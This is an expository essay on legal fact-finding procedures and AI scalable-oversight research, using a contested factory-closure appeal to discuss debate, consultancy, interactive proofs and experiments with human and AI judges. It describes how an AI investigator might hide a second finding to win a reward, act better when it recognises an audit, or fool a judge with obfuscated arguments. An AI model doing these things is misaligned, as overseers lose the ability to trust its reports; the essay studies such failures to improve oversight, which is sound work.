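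Bohlander gives a more worrying description of daily practice, in which courts almost never start "digging" on their own, partly because a judge who did so might look biased and face a motion for disqualification. The lawyers rely on the judge to tell them if the court needs more evidence. As a judge, Bohlander never saw a lawyer look for evidence that the client didn't already know about. German civil courts may therefore be good at testing evidence but not at finding it, and most of Langbein's points concern testing.

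Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied to Langbein in 1988. One of their objections, as Bohlander summarises it, was that a judge cannot know at the start of a case which issue will decide it. Bohlander answered that the judge can usually tell where to look from the legal rule, which lists what the claimant must prove. Suppose a driver claims 25,000 marks for damage to a new Mercedes, and the defendant disputes everything. The driver has to prove who caused the accident, who owned the car and what the damage cost. If he offers witnesses on the first two points but no evidence of the cost, the court can dismiss the claim without hearing the witnesses. There is no such list of the ways an 8% forecast might be wrong.

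Gross agreed that German litigation was cheaper and quicker, and thought it probably more consistent, but he was not persuaded that it was more accurate. Like Damaska, he pointed to the lack of independent evidence to check verdicts against, and he added that most disputes in both countries never reach a judgment. Consistency is only partly reassuring, since a court can make the same mistake every time. A single AI investigator that handled every appeal in a country would be very consistent, but it could repeat a mistake across all of them.

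### The kind of state that prefers an inquiry

Damaska's book *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986) links a state's legal procedure to how the state organises its officials and what purpose it gives its courts. In a hierarchy, superiors can review and correct the decisions of career officials, which requires a complete file and written reasons. Where equals share authority, and are often laypeople who serve briefly, a single oral trial with little review is more suitable.

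As for purpose, a state that mainly keeps the peace between its citizens will treat a trial as a way to settle a quarrel and leave the parties in charge of it. A state with ambitious policies will treat a trial as part of carrying them out, so it has no reason to let the parties decide which facts the court may consider or when the case ends. The two features can vary separately, which helps explain how Germany can have the same sort of career judges in all its courts and still let the parties control the facts in civil cases.

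A government that protects water through an AI administrator has an ambitious policy and a hierarchy to carry it out. On Damaska's account, such a government would tend to handle appeals by official inquiry. The inquirer may then share the government's commitment to the policy. An official who puts clean water first can have no preference between this owner and this authority, and still give the owner's evidence slightly less weight than it deserves.

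### Neutral experts and early theories

Kötz has served as an expert in both kinds of procedure. Working for a German court, he saw himself as its partner, with a duty to help it reach the correct result. When a party hired him for litigation in London, he found it hard not to take that party's side. He felt tempted to hide his doubts and overstate the strong points, and to reassure himself that the other side had an expert too.

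Field studies had found a similar pattern among American forensic experts. When opposing experts assessed the same sex offender, their scores tended to favour the side that had hired them. But lawyers might have chosen experts who already agreed with them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment instruments. They deceived the experts about who had hired them, so that some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

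Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if hiring had no effect. Asking experts whether they are biased would help little. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* quotes Murrie as saying that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively.

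This is good evidence for letting the court choose the expert. But the experiment compared two groups of partisans, so it doesn't show how accurate a court's expert would be. A court is also a client, and many German experts earn a substantial part of their living from court work. Bohlander considers this a strong incentive to do the work well, but it might also be an incentive to agree with a judge who has let a preference show.

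Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes later research that links experts' loyalty to their clients partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits existing beliefs. People without a client have that tendency too, and it is the basis of Fuller and Randall's objection that a lone investigator's first diagnosis becomes a fixed conclusion. Citing a study of how German judges dictate testimony, Allen and his co-authors argued that a judge may distort what a witness said or lead the witness towards a statement that fits the judge's own view.

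Gross replied to Fuller that the opposite was equally likely. A judge who can ask questions can test a guess and abandon it, while a silent judge can only keep guessing. Gross admitted he had no data, but he would expect well-trained judges to doubt their first guess, as we expect good doctors to doubt their first diagnosis. However, in the experiment by Lind and colleagues, the neutral students stopped searching sooner than partisans who were losing, so training would have to overcome a tendency to stop early.

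### Paying someone to look for both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why a neutral investigator might stop searching early even without bias. In their model, the investigator's pay depends on the final decision, because an employer can see the decision but not how carefully anyone searched.

Suppose the panel has let the factory run at half capacity until the appeal ends. It can keep that restriction, lift it or close the factory. One search might find evidence for the owner, such as a faulty sensor, and another might find evidence for the authority, such as a leaking tank. Each search costs the investigator 10 and has a 30% chance of success. The panel lifts the restriction if only the owner's evidence turns up, and closes the factory if only the authority's does. It keeps the restriction if neither turns up, or if both do, because they cancel out.

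A flat fee gives a self-interested investigator no reason to search, so the panel offers a bonus for any change in the restriction. One search produces a change 30% of the time. Two searches produce one only if exactly one succeeds, which happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search costs 10, the same as the first, but adds only 12 percentage points because it sometimes cancels what the first one found. To make both searches worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 10 ÷ 0.12, or about 83. The investigator then earns 35 on average for work that costs 20.

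| Chance that a search succeeds | Chance of a change after one search | Chance of a change after both | Average pay needed for both searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 22.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no bonus is enough |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | no bonus is enough |

A second search doesn't change the investigator's chance of a bonus if each search succeeds half the time, and it lowers that chance if searches succeed more often. An investigator who has found both the faulty sensor and the leaking tank also has a reason to hide one of them to collect the bonus.

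Using two advocates avoids the problem. Each receives a bonus only if the panel moves in that advocate's direction. If each search has a 30% chance of success, an advocate who searches earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A bonus of about 48 therefore covers the cost of the search. The panel pays 20 on average for both searches, and the arrangement still works if searches usually succeed.

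The result depends on linking pay to the decision. If the panel could recognise good evidence, it could pay about 33 for each piece, whichever side the evidence helped, and a single investigator would cost no more than two advocates. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, still finds partisans cheaper than impartial agents in a model where pay can depend on the information they provide.

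Real judges have other motives. Bohlander reports that judges warned lawyers about gaps in their cases because an appeal court might otherwise send the case back. Such review rewards a thorough inquiry regardless of who wins, but it requires a reviewer who can recognise a poor inquiry. Developers may train an AI investigator by rewarding results. If they rewarded it whenever its report changed a panel's decision, it would have the same reason as the human investigator to stop after one discovery or hide a second.

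### Who has the information

The parties usually know more about their dispute than any inquirer does at the start. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh this advantage against the inquirer's neutrality. They compare an adversarial court, which relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, with an inquisitor who averages a sample, and find that neither method always does better.

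In a simple example, each procedure has ten honest soil tests to draw on. The adversarial panel takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest results, while the neutral inquirer averages all ten. If the errors spread evenly over a fixed range, the midpoint is more accurate than the average, with a typical error about a third smaller. But if one test is wildly wrong, the party it helps will present it. That error moves the midpoint by half its size and the average by only a tenth.

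Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumes that an inquiring arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Even then, the adversarial procedure does strictly better, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof to learn from what the parties fail to produce. The burden of proof is the rule that determines who loses when the arbitrator remains unsure.

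In a simplified example, the owner and the authority are equally likely to be right, and a single test would settle the matter. The authority has the result 90% of the time and the owner 30% of the time. An inquirer obtains it 60% of the time, the average of the two. In the other 40% of cases the panel has to guess, and half of its guesses are wrong, so it errs in 20% of all cases.

If the parties present the evidence instead and neither produces the test result, the panel should rule for the owner, because the authority would probably have had a favourable result and shown it. The panel then makes a mistake only when the authority was right but lacked the result, which happens in 5% of all cases. When an inquirer finds no result, the panel can't draw the same inference, because an inquirer has no side.

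The burden of proof has to fall on the authority. If the panel ruled for the authority whenever nobody produced the test result, it would be wrong in 35% of cases, far more often than with the inquirer. If both parties had the result 60% of the time, the two procedures in this example would do equally well. An investigating panel can also draw conclusions from the authority's failure to hand over its logs, so a court can get some of the benefit Shin describes without adopting the whole adversarial model.

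Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested in the laboratory how well each procedure uncovered hidden facts. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some inkling of it.

That makes sense if the opponent can use an inkling to work out what to ask. A factory owner who has never seen the administrator's records is in the position where the inquirer did better. Disclosing the records to an AI advocate that can understand them would move the owner closer to the position where the parties did better.

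How the investigation is funded also matters. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still think the inquisitorial procedure may be better overall, because the state controls all spending on the investigation, whereas under the adversarial procedure the amount of investigation depends largely on what individuals can afford.

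### A human inquirer facing a superhuman decision-maker

A human judge with strong legal powers might satisfy the first three premises reasonably well in the factory case. The judge could be independent of the government, care about doing the job properly and have every record the administrator holds. The fourth premise is much harder to satisfy.

Suppose that the 8% forecast is too high because the administrator assumed a gap in the layer of clay between the factory and the wells, when the clay is actually continuous and would hold most of the solvent back. A judge who suspected this has the power to order boreholes and find out. But the assumption is one of thousands, and nothing in the file marks it as doubtful, so the judge is unlikely to know that it needs checking.

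The panel could ask the administrator which assumption, if wrong, would most change its forecast. An honest administrator might point to the clay, but the appeal would then depend on the honesty of the system whose decision the owner is contesting.

An AI investigator as capable as the administrator could find the clay assumption for itself. But as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) argues, an inquisitorial procedure needs an inquirer that already seeks the truth, and making an AI do that reliably is the problem to be solved. A government that had solved it could have put the truth-seeking AI in charge of the wells from the start.

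### Whether an investigator is easier to trust

This objection is strongest if honesty is equally hard to ensure in every job. An investigator may be easier to supervise than an administrator, mainly because it can produce much less than a decision. For example, it might tell the panel only where to drill. The panel can then hire a drilling company, and if the clay is continuous, the investigator's motives no longer matter.

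The panel would have more trouble detecting what the investigator left out. An investigator that favoured the authority could omit any mention of the clay, and three people who had never thought of the clay would not notice.

Audits could catch some omissions. Auditors could plant 100 errors in old case files, 50 that hurt the owner and 50 that hurt the authority, and count how many of each the investigator reports. If it reported 45 of the errors that hurt the authority but only 30 of those that hurt the owner, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The administrator's forecasts are harder to audit this way, because nobody knows the right answer to a real forecast.

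The experiment by Murrie and colleagues would also work better on an AI. Researchers can give two fresh copies of an AI system the same file, telling one that the owner commissioned the report and the other that the authority did, whereas they cannot make a psychologist forget a file and score it again for the other side. They could also change the order of the evidence to test whether the system keeps to the first plausible theory it forms.

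A system that passed these tests could still be unreliable. It might recognise an audit and behave better than it would in a real appeal. Human auditors can also plant only the kinds of error they can think of. And changing the client's name will not reveal a bias that does not depend on the client, such as a tendency to overlook mistakes by an administrator built on the same model.

An investigator also has less direct power than an administrator. It cannot close a factory, and the panel can replace it. But Allen and his co-authors worried that court-appointed experts could become "secret judges", and this worry is more serious with an AI investigator. Bohlander never felt that he was giving up his power to decide, because a judge can reject an unconvincing or unintelligible report and order another. A superhuman investigator may be able to make every report convincing, even the wrong ones.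 If the panel always accepts them, the investigator decides the appeal and needs to be as trustworthy as the administrator.

The objection is therefore weak when the investigator leads the panel to a broken sensor or a layer of clay. It still applies fully if the investigator only reports that the chance of contamination is 3%, not 8%, because the panel could check neither figure and would have no better reason to believe the investigator's than the administrator's.

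## How a weak judge can check a stronger witness: results from computation theory

A panel that cannot check a forecast directly may still be able to question whoever produced it. Computation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work a problem takes, has exact results about situations like this. In its models, a judge with little time must settle a yes-or-no question by hearing witnesses who have unlimited ability and may be lying. In some models the judge leads the questioning, and in another, two opponents argue before the judge.

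The judge can make only quick checks, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists call this polynomial time. Trying every setting of a row of on-off switches is not quick, because each extra switch doubles the work, and 300 switches have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. A procedure solves a problem if an honest witness can convince the judge of the right answer and a liar has only a small, known probability of convincing the judge of a wrong one.

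### Written proofs, questions and debates

In the simplest procedure, the witness hands over a document and the judge reads it. The problems that a judge can settle this way form the class NP. For example, finding a conference timetable without clashes may take a very long search, but checking a finished timetable is easy. A document helps less if the witness claims that no such timetable exists, since there seems to be no short proof that every possible timetable fails.

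The judge can do more by asking questions that the witness cannot predict. If the witness could predict them, it could write out its answers beforehand, and the judge would gain nothing over reading a document. With random questions, a single untrusted witness can convince the judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. Theorists call this result IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

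A judge can also question several witnesses separately, as police do with suspects. The witnesses may agree on a story in advance, but they can't communicate during the questioning, and none of them knows what the others are being asked. They can convince the judge of any true claim in NEXP, a class that includes claims whose written proofs would be far too long for anyone to read. The judge asks each witness about a few places in the proof and compares the answers. This result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for "multi-prover interactive proofs".

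In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. They also showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

| Procedure | Who leads the questioning | What the judge can settle |
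|---|---|---|
| Written proof | Nobody | NP |
| One witness, random questions | The judge | PSPACE |
| Separated witnesses, random questions | The judge | NEXP |
| Debate | The two opponents | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains all of NP, and NEXP contains all of PSPACE. Theorists expect each class to be larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

Judge-led questioning is therefore no weaker in principle than debate, and it may be stronger when the witnesses are separated. This weakens the objection that an inquisitorial procedure needs an investigator who already seeks the truth, because in an interactive proof the judge leads the inquiry and nobody has to trust the witness.

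Debate can match the power of questioning separated witnesses if each side may cross-examine saved copies of the other, a rule described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020). The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it cannot tailor its answers to that part. A debater with a vague story therefore has to commit to the details or contradict itself.

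### Catching a liar with one random question

The main tool in the proof that IP = PSPACE is the sum-check protocol. Suppose a factory pipe has two valves, *x* and *y*, each either closed (0) or open (1), and the leak in litres a day is 3*x* + 2*y* + *xy*. The four possible settings give leaks of 0, 3, 2 and 6 litres, which add up to 11. The judge wants to know this total but has no time to calculate it, and a lying witness claims it is 12.

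The judge first asks the witness to sum over *y* only and leave *x* as an unknown. The correct answer is 7*x* + 2, which gives 2 when *x* is 0 and 9 when *x* is 1. The liar cannot send that, because 2 and 9 add up to 11 and it claimed 12. It has to send a different straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 6*x* + 3, which gives 3 and 9.

The judge then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for *x*. No valve has a setting of 10, but the formula still produces a number. The liar's line gives 63. The original formula gives 30 when *y* is 0 and 42 when *y* is 1, a total of 72, so the witness lied.

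Two different straight lines cross at most once. These two cross at *x* = 1, so the lying witness would have gone undetected only if the judge had picked 1, a chance of 1 in 101. Greater intelligence would not have helped the witness, because it had to commit to a line before it heard the number.

With 300 valves the judge could not do the final addition either. Instead, the judge would treat the 63 as a new claim and repeat the procedure for the next valve. After 300 rounds every valve has a number, and the judge works out the formula once. If each number comes from a range of a million, the liar's chance of escaping is at most 300 in a million, or 0.03%. (The full protocol keeps the numbers manageable by using remainders after division by a large prime.)

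If the administrator had calculated its 8% from agreed inputs by a fixed formula, a method of this kind could let the panel confirm the calculation without repeating it. The panel would still not know whether the inputs, such as the assumed gap in the clay layer, were right.

### Narrowing a calculation to one line

A debate is another way to find the error. Suppose the authority's advocate says the factory lost 94 kilograms of solvent over 16 months, and the owner's advocate says the total is lower. The panel has time to open only one month's record. The authority's advocate has to split the total into a figure for each half of the period, the owner's advocate says which figure is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half.

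| Months in dispute | Authority's figures | Owner's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 (94 kg) | 40 for months 1–8, 54 for months 9–16 | 54 is wrong |
| 9–16 (54 kg) | 31 for months 9–12, 23 for months 13–16 | 31 is wrong |
| 9–12 (31 kg) | 10 for months 9–10, 21 for months 11–12 | 21 is wrong |
| 11–12 (21 kg) | 15 for month 11, 6 for month 12 | 15 is wrong |

The panel opens the record for month 11, finds a loss of 5 kilograms and rules for the owner. If the true total had been 94, the authority's advocate could have given correct figures throughout, and the record would have matched them whichever month the owner chose. A list of a million entries would take only 20 rounds.

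Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to a long simulation. One side states the situation at the midpoint and the other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. This works only if each step has one determined result, so it would not work for a forecast that simulates rainfall with random draws.

The judge can decide correctly after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. In the paper's procedure, one side writes out every step of the calculation and the other points to one that is wrong. For a calculation with a million simple logical steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step the objector means, and three more for that step's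 result and its two inputs. For *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

The paper also proves that the problems debate can decide efficiently are essentially those for which the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No debate could do much better, because when an answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited ability. The paper lists as open questions whether the result holds for limited debaters and whether debates between real language models come close to it.

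### Questions that need human judgement

The sum-check protocol required calculating the leak with a valve set to 10, which is possible with a formula. But a panel member can only say whether a danger is acceptable with the valve open or closed, because the question is meaningless for a valve set to 10.

Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see. If a calculation may consult an arbitrary oracle, IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP both fail, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, and later work explain. Debate keeps its full power, and the reason is fairly simple. Let *H* be the judge's final test on a question *q*. The first debater is right if there is an opening statement *x*₁ such that, for every reply *y*₁, there is a further statement *x*₂, and so on, that makes *H* accept:

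∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Every problem in PSPACE has this form, and it makes no difference whether *H* is a formula or consults a person. This is probably computation theory's best argument for using advocates, because almost any real appeal requires a panel to exercise judgement.

Chen and colleagues answer that debate is demanding too, because it requires two equally able AIs with the right incentives, one of which must be telling the truth. They show that the judge needs only one untrusted witness if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong.

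For example, suppose a conclusion rests on 5,000 human judgements and would survive errors in 5% of them. A witness who wants to prove the opposite has to misreport more than 250 of them. A judge who checks 60 of the reported judgements at random will miss every false one less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%). The witness must also prove that the conclusion follows from the judgements it reported, but that is a formal problem, which an ordinary interactive proof can handle.

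A judge can return an AI witness to an earlier state, which no court can do with a human one. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge saves the AI's state, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The AI has no memory of its first answer, so it cannot fit the second to it. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the judge consulted the oracle, an image classifier, a median of about 76 times to check calculations that would have needed up to 67 million consultations to repeat. The guarantee holds even against a witness with unlimited computing power, but not against one that can store information somewhere the judge does not reset.

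The factory forecast may not be robust. If it depends on one wrong assumption about clay, out of 5,000 assumptions, 60 random checks have only a 1.2% chance of including it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no interactive proof with a single witness can work for every calculation that consults an oracle, because some calculations are this fragile. An opposing advocate who knows about the clay could direct the panel to that assumption. This suggests that advocates are most useful when the result depends on one hidden error that the other side can find.

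### The cost of telling the truth

An honest witness in the 300-valve example might have to add up more numbers than any computer could. The theorems assume that witnesses have unlimited ability, but real AI systems have limits, even if those limits far exceed the panel's. Refuting an easily told lie might therefore require more computation than an AI system can do. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that experiments will have to show whether this is true in any particular setting.

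*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In one result, for a calculation that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the honest side's work grows roughly as *T* log *T* and the judge's as *S* log *T*. Other versions allow for randomness and for inconsistent human judgements.

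In their example, an AI drafts a long contract, and a person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of passages, however long the contract is. But the AI must be able to set out its reasoning in steps that a human could in principle check in full, even if that would take years. For purely formal problems, theorists had already found similarly efficient proofs with a single witness, so efficiency alone is not a reason to prefer debate.

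The 8% forecast might not meet that condition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may have a short argument that another AI could follow, but be unable to produce the version a human could judge because it is too long. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which lets a dishonest debater hide an error.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side was able to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument, and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Mathematicians have quick tests which show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The honest debater proves that the number has prime factors by using one of these tests. The dishonest debater picks some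 number *X* and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor of *X* or larger.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one, since anyone who could always identify the false claim could find the factors by repeated halving. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest side could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They found no similar way to expose the trick in the physics debates.

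There is a general method for building such arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly asserts plausible sub-claims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten independent sub-claims, a debater with a wrong answer has about a 99.9% chance of having asserted at least one falsehood, without knowing which sub-claim is false. The judge sees two long arguments, one entirely correct and the other almost entirely correct.

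Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust an argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. When the debaters have limited ability, the class of questions the judge can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which contains the questions whose answers have written proofs that the judge can check with the help of random choices. Limited advocates who can write out the whole argument may therefore save the judge a great deal of reading, but they do not let the judge decide harder questions.

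A dishonest debater can, with little effort, set an honest opponent an enormous task, according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One side, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

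Suppose a dishonest prover's argument has 100 steps and one flaw, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows where the flaw is. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰). The prover cannot gain by disputing any of these estimates, because it knows no more about the steps than the estimator does.

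However, an estimator could give the same 99% to each of 100 steps that are all true. The conclusion would again look doubtful, and the honest prover could raise the estimate for any one step by only one percentage point. The guarantee therefore covers only problems with a stable breakdown into parts, where small errors in the probabilities do not change the answer. In its list of open problems, AISI adds that the honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which part to pursue, and that the procedure omits the counterarguments of an ordinary debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers an improved protocol, but for the same class of stable problems. A forecast that depends on one assumption about clay may fall outside that class.

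### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge in most of these proofs carries out every check perfectly. People are less reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to only 57.6%.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human error in a procedure with a single witness. A large language model (LLM) makes a claim and a person questions it. The person may ask for explanations, but only passed checks count towards accepting the claim, so an eloquent answer earns nothing by itself. The procedure has four main conditions:

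- The claim is definitely true or false, and stays the same throughout the review.
- Each check that counts has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the AI presents its answers in a confusing way.
- The person can complete enough checks to reach the standard for acceptance before a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

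Suppose the person carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, and a false claim passes a correct check with probability at most *q*. In the worst case, the false claim passes every check carried out incorrectly, so its overall probability of passing is at most *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. If any check fails, the person stops and rejects the claim. They accept it once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the evidence has to reach 20.

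Under these rules, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, whatever the AI does. When the claim is false, each check has a probability of at most *q̄* of multiplying the evidence by 1/*q̄*, and otherwise reduces it to zero. On average, the evidence therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

Each extra check is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI answers a question adequately, a true claim survives *n* checks with a probability of at least (*ac*)ⁿ. The number of checks therefore has to be high enough to catch false claims but low enough that true ones are likely to survive.

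Whether a given number of checks is enough depends mostly on how much each one can reveal. In one of the paper's examples, an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person checks the result by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong result passes each check at most half the time. After five checks, a wrong answer has at most a 3.3% chance of being accepted, and a right answer has at least a 91% chance. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error.

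In another example, an AI claims that a conference timetable meets all of 100 requirements, and the person checks one requirement at random in each round. If only one is violated, each check has a 1% chance of picking it. With *c* at 90%, the person needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk to 5%, and would almost certainly make a mistake in one of them. If the person spends four rounds in five following up suspicions instead of choosing at random, the number rises to 1,663, because the method counts only the random checks. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

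The difference comes from how widely the error is spread. The false line in the sum-check example was wrong everywhere except at one point, so almost any random question exposed it. A clash in a timetable appears in only one place, so the person finds it only if they happen to look there.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested how reliably people perform such checks. An average success rate would not be enough, because the bound has to hold after any sequence of answers that a hostile AI might choose. The factory panel would also struggle to estimate its checks' chance of exposing a bad forecast. It could check a random sample of the administrator's stated assumptions, but if the mistake was something the administrator never considered, the forecast could pass every check. The method also does not apply to contested judgements, such as whether an 8% risk justifies closing the factory.

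## Experiments on judges who hear one or two AI advocates

Since 2023, researchers have tested what human and AI judges learn from better-informed experts. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert argue for one answer and can usually ask questions.

The usual design starts with a question that has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. In a debate, two experts each defend one answer. In a consultancy, the researchers assign a single expert one of the answers at random, so the expert defends the wrong one half the time. The judge then picks an answer, and the researchers count how often judges choose correctly under each procedure.

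### What consultancy leaves out

Consultancy resembles inquisitorial procedure in that the judge questions a witness and no opponent interrupts, but it lacks most of what an inquisitorial judge relies on. The judge in a consultancy cannot demand files, call other witnesses or appoint an expert, and the only witness is partisan.

In the factory case, the equivalent would be a panel that tossed a coin to choose between the owner's advocate and the authority's, then ruled after hearing and questioning only that one. No court works like that. The experiments measure what a second partisan advocate adds to the first, which is a narrower question than whether adversarial procedure works better than inquisitorial procedure.

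In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for a different purpose, to imitate the worst case of training AI models on human ratings. Developers often train models this way, but if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

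### The first clear result

Earlier experiments with debates of one or two turns had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues let the debates run for as long as the judge wanted. The questions were about science fiction stories, averaging roughly 28,000 characters in length, which the debating experts had read and the judge had not. Experts could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could tell they were real. The judge could ask questions in every round but lost a few points for each extra round.

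The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. In some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts.

| Experts | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human experts, debate did better by ten percentage points. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference that large would turn up about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story.

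The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge could ask about anything in the story but didn't know what was in it. A human judge would have the same trouble with the clay layer in the factory case.

Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie in the other's opening statement. A court could prevent judges from stopping this early by requiring a second round.

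When GPT-4 argued the cases, judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between the procedures, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges in 40% of cases. The GPT-4 sessions are therefore weak evidence about how judges would fare against a consultant that deceives well.

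The advantage of debate also depends heavily on how often the consultant is dishonest. If half of the human consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones and 60% of the time with the dishonest ones. If 90% of the consultants had been honest and the judges had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in debate. A judge who believed every consultant would then have been right 90% of the time.

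So a single AI investigator doesn't need to be perfectly honest to compete with two partisans. But the panel would need good evidence of how often the investigator was honest, and an average rate could mislead it, because an investigator that was honest in 90% of appeals might save its dishonesty for the most important ones.

### When the judge can see everything

The experts in that experiment had read the story and the judges hadn't. The same group of people filled both roles, so the experts and judges differed little in ability. Michael and colleagues had mainly created a gap in access to information, like the one the factory owner faces without the administrator's logs.

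In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges who heard one AI advocate and judges who heard two. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems more capable than the supervisor. Weaker AI models judged arguments by a stronger one on nine sets of 128 questions each. For three sets, only the advocates could read the source text. For the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advocates saw.

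Debate beat consultancy in both cases. Khan and colleagues had already found the same with AI debaters on a single reading test with a hidden text. But Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge did with no help. That comparison is more useful for a court, because advocates waste a panel's time if it does just as well without them.

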